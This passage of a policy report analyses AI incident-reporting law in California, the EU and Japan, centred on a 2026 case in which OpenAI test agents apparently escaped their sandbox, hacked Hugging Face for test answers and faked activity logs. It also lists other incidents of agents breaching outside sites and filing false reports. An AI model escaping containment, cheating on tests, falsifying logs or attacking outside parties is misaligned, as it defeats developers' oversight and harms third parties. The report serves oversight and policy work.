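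McCandlish says the threshold also left the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers the gap a mistake. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold could newly cover more of its models than of theirs, which makes the proposal more credible than most corporate advice about regulation.

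David Sacks, the president's adviser, objected to the same figure in a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In California, the revenue test would protect most start-ups from the heavier duties. A start-up above the figure Sacks objected to would still have to publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and respect the whistleblower rules.

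A lower threshold would also go out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. A capability test would measure danger more directly, but a company would not know whether the law covered a model until someone had tested it. The law could require testing for models above a low computing threshold and base a company's duties on the results.

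California cannot quickly change the definitions in its law. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust them, so the Department of Technology can only recommend new ones, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The legislature would then have to pass another law to adopt them.

### Costs and differing state rules

There is little evidence on compliance costs. In the letters quoted by the committee, neither Anthropic nor the trade associations opposing SB 53 gave a figure. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. The law partly supports this claim, because a company can meet the transparency requirement with the system card it would normally publish with a new model. Nothing in SB 53 suggests that compliance would be a significant expense for a company with $500 million in revenue.

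The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations worried more about legal exposure. They said a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. This objection has some force, although the law ties each fine to the severity of the violation. They also argued that a company may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. That objection is weak, since a company can amend its report later. They also feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the quarterly summaries from the state, a risk that grows with every state that collects them.

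Companies also object to following different rules in different states. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, answered that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Anthropic took a similar view of SB 53, preferring a federal law but saying it thought AI would advance before there was "consensus in Washington".

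For now, complying with all three laws is manageable. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in each state, and one framework can probably serve for all three. Compliance would become harder if the three attorneys general interpreted that framework differently, or if more states passed laws with their own definitions.

Even if Congress doesn't override their laws, both California and Illinois could accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own. California can do this for incident reporting if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision, but under the May text a federal rule would qualify only if it also required independent audits.

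## The Hugging Face breach: who had to report it

The duty to report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that it had been testing the models internally. OpenAI also reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules for general-purpose models. California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report.

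### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the environment or attack another company. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

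Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face had already gone public, and someone else might have traced the attack to OpenAI, which makes OpenAI's openness weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure.

### California's definition

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* is by Arnold and Llerena (2026), who work at the Institute for Law & AI, as do Winter and Bullock. It tests the breach against the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the paper rules these out because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The fourth category, a model's deception of its developer, has three conditions.

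| Condition | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available to finish the task |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company | The agents were being evaluated at the time, with safeguards off |
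| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The models could attack a company without human direction | Nobody was hurt, and the breach was far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the condition about deception much easier to meet. The statute excludes a test only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, so Arnold and Llerena have a better argument than KQED, whose stricter reading excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

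The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of catastrophe a little, and the statute does not define how large an increase is "material".

The law's computing threshold may also exclude the breach. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said it does, but no public data confirm how much computation OpenAI used to train the internal model mainly responsible for the breach.

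At an August 10 hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's conclusion is defensible, but less obvious now that investigators have found the faked logs. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

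The definition also partly defeats the law's purpose. According to the legislature's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. But a developer has to report deception only after concluding that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which often takes an investigation to establish.

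If the breach had qualified for reporting under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to give the date, the reason the incident was reportable, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The agents compromised Hugging Face after July 9, so the 15-day deadline for reporting the break-in could not have expired before July 24. OpenAI published its account on July 21. The required report could therefore have arrived later than the voluntary disclosure and contained less information.

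Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode makes the more modest claim that California could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to guard against loss of control. Audits might have uncovered poor containment before July, but only if the auditors had examined OpenAI's test environments.

### The European definition

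The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

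Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and there is no public evidence of a serious violation of rights. "Property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, OpenAI had no duty to report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, this problem arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

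The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own weights. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a company has good reason to follow its reading.

"Related to the model" could be read as covering only attacks on a model. LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by a model, because a model that copies its own weights is the attacker rather than the target. The code supports this reading, since signatories must report a serious breach if their model's involvement led to it.

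A second difficulty is that the Act covers models on the EU market, and it is unclear whether it also covers purely internal ones. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the internal model that led the attack. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on July 9, before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI concludes that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the Act, and that a proper report would then have to cover the internal model too. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if OpenAI had used only the internal model.

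OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began looking into the incident (Fischer and Presta 2026, in *AI Goes Off Script*). The Commission's broad reading and OpenAI's signature on the code probably help explain why Europe received a report, but they did not guarantee that OpenAI would report every incident. LawAI says OpenAI did not report an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby language, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government portal.

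### When companies decided what to disclose

Several other incidents became public after the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders often learned of them late.

| What happened | When | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of them malicious | May 2026 | It became widely known only after the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May | Reuters revealed it months later |
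| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI told the government in September, a month after discovering the breach |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Anthropic told the government and disclosed it publicly in October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |
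| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | 2026 | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked |

The Australian case is the clearest failure of disclosure. OpenAI sent its warning to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Under a duty to send a short notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have told the government about a month sooner, if the legal definition had covered the breach.

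Such a deadline would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip. A company that monitors its agents badly can meet every deadline that starts with discovery. LawAI therefore wants reporting laws to require companies to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents.

OpenAI did become more open. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most were from May or June, so the public learned about many of them months later. Even so, OpenAI disclosed more than any existing law clearly required.

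OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach, but only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, but a government deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next test would also want to know what the company knew in May.

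Voluntary disclosure can penalise companies because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and warned that other companies might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Meta disclosed an incident of its own within weeks.

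### Which events a law should cover

In August OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. It had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for behaviour that might get past another organisation's defences and expose its confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks eighteen days earlier.

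Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that these requirements might create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for them (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The concern is reasonable for monitoring and security, which OpenAI says have cost it a lot of money and delayed its research. It is a much weaker objection to reporting, because a developer that already knows about a break-in can describe it at little expense.

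LawAI proposed a broader set of amendments to SB 53. Developers would have to report certain observable events, whether or not anyone was hurt:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals an unreleased model's weights
- a model circumvents its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure

Developers would also report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety, public health or national security. The duty would apply to any general-purpose model a frontier developer had built, including one still in training, so nobody would first have to establish how much computation it used. Cal OES could add categories by regulation, without new legislation.

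In October, three federal agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance with another definition. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent compromises its operator's controls by doing something important that nobody told it to do. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance separately covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It excludes cases in which an attacker was directing the agent.

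The choice of definition makes a large difference to what officials would hear about. On a plain reading, the four definitions would apply as follows:

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | LawAI's proposal | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems packages | Unlikely | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| Medicare breach | Unlikely | Probably | Yes | Probably |
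| Visa applications | No | No | Perhaps, as a near miss or an important event | Probably |
| Foreign spies steal an unreleased model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes | No, because an outsider caused it |

OpenAI's wording fits the incident that embarrassed the company but leaves out the theft of weights, which could give a hostile government a dangerous model. LawAI's list is better because a developer can usually tell whether the events on it have happened without having to decide what a model intended or how much catastrophic risk had risen.

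LawAI's proposal could also overwhelm Cal OES with reports. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and many of those attempts might count as circumventing a developer's controls. Arnold and Llerena suggest short initial notices for urgent incidents, with details later, and periodic or aggregated reports for less serious ones. A workable version of the proposal might require prompt reports whenever a model affects an outsider, and quarterly counts of attempts that stayed inside the company. The duty to report whatever a developer considers important would be harder to enforce, because the state would have to prove what the company believed.

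### Powers to follow up

SB 53 gives California no power to demand a technical investigation or a second report, even though the first report on a complicated incident will usually be incomplete. Arnold and Llerena list questions OpenAI's initial account left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

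LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the models with outside experts and publish its findings. It would also require developers to preserve evidence for five years. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, goes further and recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. European law doesn't require independent investigations either. The brief also recommends that regulators check that companies have made the fixes they promised.

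With these powers, an investigator could have asked what OpenAI knew in May. But the investigator would also need staff who understood the answers, and officials would need legal authority to share what they learned. SB 53 does not authorise California to share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same weakness. LawAI wants the state to be able to send those companies confidential alerts.

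### What aviation's protected reports have achieved

American pilots have reported close calls under legal protection since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

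The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then established a national reporting system and, in 1976, put NASA in charge of it. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic tells NASA about a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and gives the person proof of having reported.
3. NASA alerts people who can fix the hazard and adds anonymised reports to a public database.
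4. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it waives any fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days.

The protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and it does not replace mandatory reporting. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board can subpoena evidence for its investigations.

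NASA has received more than two million reports, so people trust the arrangement enough to use it. Its effect on safety is harder to measure. The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government-industry group. But the team also drew on accident investigations and other safety data, and aircraft and pilot training improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from protected reports. NASA warns that voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is.

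Protection can also go wrong when it covers companies. The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing violations and correcting them promptly. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for days, and an FAA supervisor who knew did not stop it. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine the following year, after inspectors complained to Congress. AI companies should therefore get legal protection only if they stop the dangerous activity, and someone other than the official who granted the protection should check that they have.

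Under the aviation model, the handling of the summer's AI events would have depended on their consequences. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches at once, and an independent body would have investigated them without letting the company choose the dates or the questions. If a model had escaped its test environment and harmed nobody outside, OpenAI could have reported it under legal protection, and a neutral agency could have warned other developers. OpenAI's irregular activity in May might have prompted such a warning. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar breakouts, though no one can know whether a warning would have prevented theirs.

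Research on AI reporting suggests a similar combination. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other industries to argue for a hybrid system for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels could work together.

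Two features of aviation will be hard to reproduce. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. A pilot who reports may also avoid losing a licence, while an AI company currently faces less risk of punishment. The main US law against hacking requires intentional unauthorised access, which is difficult to prove when a model acted without instructions. LawAI thinks prosecutors should test that law and wants Congress to extend it to developers whose recklessness leads to a break-in. If Congress did so, developers would gain more from legal protection for prompt, candid reports.

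Companies already face some legal risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face breach, and a detailed report could help a regulator or someone suing the company. Kolt and colleagues proposed protection from liability for this reason. The EU's code of practice says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company that reports can still face penalties for what happened. GovAI recommends testing stronger protections in pilot schemes, which is sensible because there is little evidence about how they affect AI companies.

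### Changes since the breach

Newsom responded on September 18 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. They had to consider expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large frontier developers had recently reported. The order itself did not change what companies had to report.

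The state published the recommendations on November 18. They include broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Johnson describes them as a blueprint for legislation (*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America (*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

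In September, California Governor Newsom signed laws to certify organisations that can assess AI models and to register AI auditors. The executive order requires officials to publish the assessors' application procedures by May 2027. These laws may provide the investigators that a better reporting law would need, but neither requires a developer to disclose a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

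The federal government has moved toward faster reporting without a new law, and companies can still decline to follow its guidance. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Hoefer expects the resulting records to help officials see which failures recur and which safeguards work. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, analyse the causes of each incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

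The New York and Illinois reporting duties that begin in January will not close the gap, because they use the same definition. Fischer and Presta say no known breakout has clearly met it.

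## The European Union's binding duties and Japan's cooperative law

OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026. Twelve days later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of frontier models. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for these developers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

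Japan's parliament passed a law on AI in May 2025. It contains no fines and asks companies to cooperate with the government. In November 2026, a government working group recommended adding penalties and noted that some companies had not cooperated.

### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. California's threshold is ten times higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials can learn of a model while it is still in training.

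The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable and change the threshold without a new law, while California can do neither. Some of the 2026 Claude models that fall below California's threshold may exceed the European one, and the Commission could designate others if it knew enough about their capabilities.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also settle, at least provisionally, when a modified model counts as a new one. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures computation rather than danger, and a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

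Unlike California, the EU has no revenue test. A start-up that trained one very large model would have the same basic duties as Google, although the EU's code of practice simplifies some procedures for small companies.

### What developers must give the AI Office

The Act states the duties in a few lines. A developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025, turns these duties into procedures. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the code, or it can convince the Commission in some other way.

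Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories produce two main documents. The safety framework explains how the company will look for risks, which levels of risk it will not accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. It has to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each model, the company also writes a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, with test results, a description of the safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. LawAI notes that the results must describe the model "fully elicited", meaning testers have tried to draw out everything it can do.

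Companies send these documents to the AI Office, which therefore receives much more information than California does, though the public may see only summaries. But the model report is due only when the model goes on sale, and a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials who want to examine the evidence before a release have to request it.

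European law also deals better with weak safety frameworks. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, California could hold OpenAI only to the commitments in its own framework. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks regardless of what their frameworks require, so a company could fully follow a weak framework and still break the law. The Commission would then have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, which is harder than proving that it broke a commitment.

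### Who signed the code

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

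Meta still has to obey the Act. According to LawAI, the Commission has told signatories that they can expect "increased trust" and that it will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign must work out its own way to comply and can expect more questions about it. This gives companies an incentive to sign voluntarily, which the American nanomaterials programme did not offer.

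### The Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

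The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A developer can also be liable for giving false or incomplete answers, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe.

Before fining a company, the Commission has to show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. By contrast, the US directive against Fable 5 gave no specific details, according to Anthropic.

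### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

So far the Commission is publicly known to have used only the mildest of these powers. In October 2026 it sent requests for information to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face breach, and to Anthropic, whose model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected anyone based in the EU. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal investigations that month or in January.

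The requests already demonstrate one advantage over California's law, because the AI Office could follow up a report that it had judged insufficient.

The Commission's power to punish anyone is much less certain. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests when their models got out. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

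The Commission's case looks strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released when the agents compromised Hugging Face. Some legal scholars cited by LawAI also argue that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for its launch. LawAI adds that the Act requires developers to attack their own models in tests, so it would be odd to exempt an incident from the reporting duty because it happened during one.

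None of this helps much with a model that its developer never intends to sell, such as the internal model that led the attack. If the companies' reading of the exemption prevails, the EU will have strong powers over products but weak powers over internal deployment, which governments know least about.

The process is also slow. Formal investigations opened in December would come about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Commission would still have to gather evidence and hear the companies. That pace is acceptable for deciding on a fine, but if a model were about to cause serious harm, the Commission would need to use its power to restrict access much faster than it has handled these questions.

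### Costs, delayed releases and staff

There is little evidence about the cost of the European duties, and much of it consists of complaints made before anyone could enforce them. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Mistral signed the code of practice within weeks, which suggests it could accept the duties on frontier models even if it disliked other parts of the Act.

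For the largest developers, the extra cost is probably small. They already test their models and publish safety frameworks, and California requires much of the same work. If a company hired 50 specialists solely to deal with the AI Office, at €300,000 each, it would spend €15 million a year. That is 0.05% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €30 billion and 15% for one with €100 million, although the smaller company would surely hire fewer people. The lack of a revenue test therefore matters more for European developers than for OpenAI or Google.

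Meta and Apple both held back AI products from the EU in 2024, but their decisions are poor evidence that the AI Act delays frontier models. Meta withheld its Llama models that can interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation, while it was in a dispute over the use of personal data for training. Apple postponed its AI features for the iPhone and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Both decisions came at least seven months before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. They do show that a developer may keep a product from 450 million people to avoid legal trouble. The clearest government-imposed delays of 2026, to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, happened in the United States without any federal AI statute.

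Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its powers do. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but the office also promotes AI research and start-ups and helps carry out the rest of the Act. Only one of its units deals mainly with the safety of the most capable models. The Act allows the office to hire outside experts, but its own staff must still decide what to ask them and whether to believe the answers.

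If the office begins to test models itself, it will also have to contain them. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorized actions during ten of its evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan instead worried that too much regulation would hold back an industry in which it was already behind. In December 2024 a government panel recommended legal rules only where companies could not be expected to act on their own, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). But the panel wanted a law letting officials ask for information from companies at home and abroad.

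The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 1, 2025, follows this advice. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains the two articles most relevant here. Under Article 16, the government is to collect information about how people develop and use AI, and to analyse cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights. Officials can then give guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". Under Article 7, companies that use AI in their business are to cooperate with government policy.

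Neither article carries a penalty, but officials presented publicly naming offenders as one of the measures available to them. That is a reasonable threat against a company that depends on Japanese customers' trust, but a weaker one against a foreign developer that would rather accept bad press in Japan than hand over its test results.

It was also unclear when officials could start requesting information. In May 2025 the responsible minister, Minoru Kiuchi, answered a question in the Diet about sexual deepfakes. He said the government could investigate cases in which AI might infringe people's rights and existing laws were hard to apply, according to the parliamentary guide 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*. Article 16, however, refers to cases in which an infringement has occurred. Seventeen months later, a member of the government's working group was still asking whether officials could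 request a report when there was only a risk of infringement. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because the government most needs information before the harm happens.

### What Japan learned

Article 16 has produced few public results. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office responded to harm already publicly visible online by asking X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. The minister in charge said that the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved.

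The government also carried out inquiries under Article 16. In its outline of November 18, 2026, the working group officially acknowledged that some companies refused to cooperate with these inquiries despite their duty to do so, as described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline does not name the companies or the inquiries, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the inquiries concerned frontier models, deepfakes or something else.

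A separate Japanese scheme has similar limits. On October 26 the government began accepting filings under a voluntary code under which AI companies disclose information about their training data. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that five companies filed on the first day. Google and the Japanese company ABEJA said they would not answer copyright holders' questions about particular web addresses. The code has no legal force, and officials do not review the filings. The EU legally requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, although a summary would not answer such questions either.

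There is no public record of what, if anything, Japan learned from foreign developers about their unreleased models. Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluates models but cannot demand access to them. In June 2026, about six months after adopting its AI plan, the government published a draft revision. The revision promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers and was written with Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. American agencies had struggled to get access to Mythos, and Japan, unlike them, was dealing with a foreign developer.

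### Japan's turn towards penalties

The working group first met on October 28. One member said that voluntary information-gathering had worked only in some places, and that the law might now have to require certain disclosures. Another pointed out that existing Japanese laws mostly regulate the use of AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules. Others worried that companies unsure whether the law covered them would hold back, and that domestic companies would bear the whole burden if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad.

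The November outline is meant to address both groups' concerns. It keeps the policy of promoting AI and rejects penalties for developing or using it. Providers of highly capable models would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and officials could demand further information and issue orders. Only companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order would be penalized. 日本時事新聞 reports that the outline calls these penalties "indirect".

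This design suits a government that does not yet know what precautions to require. It penalizes companies for withholding information without making officials write detailed safety standards. Its weakness is that a careless company faces no penalty until officials ask it a question or tell it to change something. Officials could demand information when serious harm seemed likely as well as after it had occurred, but they would first have to suspect a problem. A duty to report near misses, such as a model's escape from its test environment, would give them reason to suspect one.

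The working group heard from six companies on November 11. Anthropic said voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and risk reports every six months, and wanted each country to accept the same evaluation and report. Google asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before release, and to limit incident reports to events such as those that caused serious damage in Japan. Under that limit, Japanese officials would probably have received no report of the Hugging Face breach. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the same rules for foreign and domestic companies. OpenAI's submission is not public.

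A government panel outlined a bill along these lines on November 27, and ministers hope to finish it soon and submit it to the Diet, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), an IT之家 article citing Kyodo News, describes the bill's main purpose as dealing with threats such as AI that gets out of control. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison.

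Japan held its first meeting on how to replace the voluntary core of its law about 14 months after the law took full effect. The United States took nine years to make the equivalent change for nanomaterials. A clause in the Japanese law helped by directing the government to review how the law is working and act if necessary. But the clause sets no deadline and no criteria for deciding that the law has failed, so a less worried government could have left it unchanged.

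### South Korea's middle course

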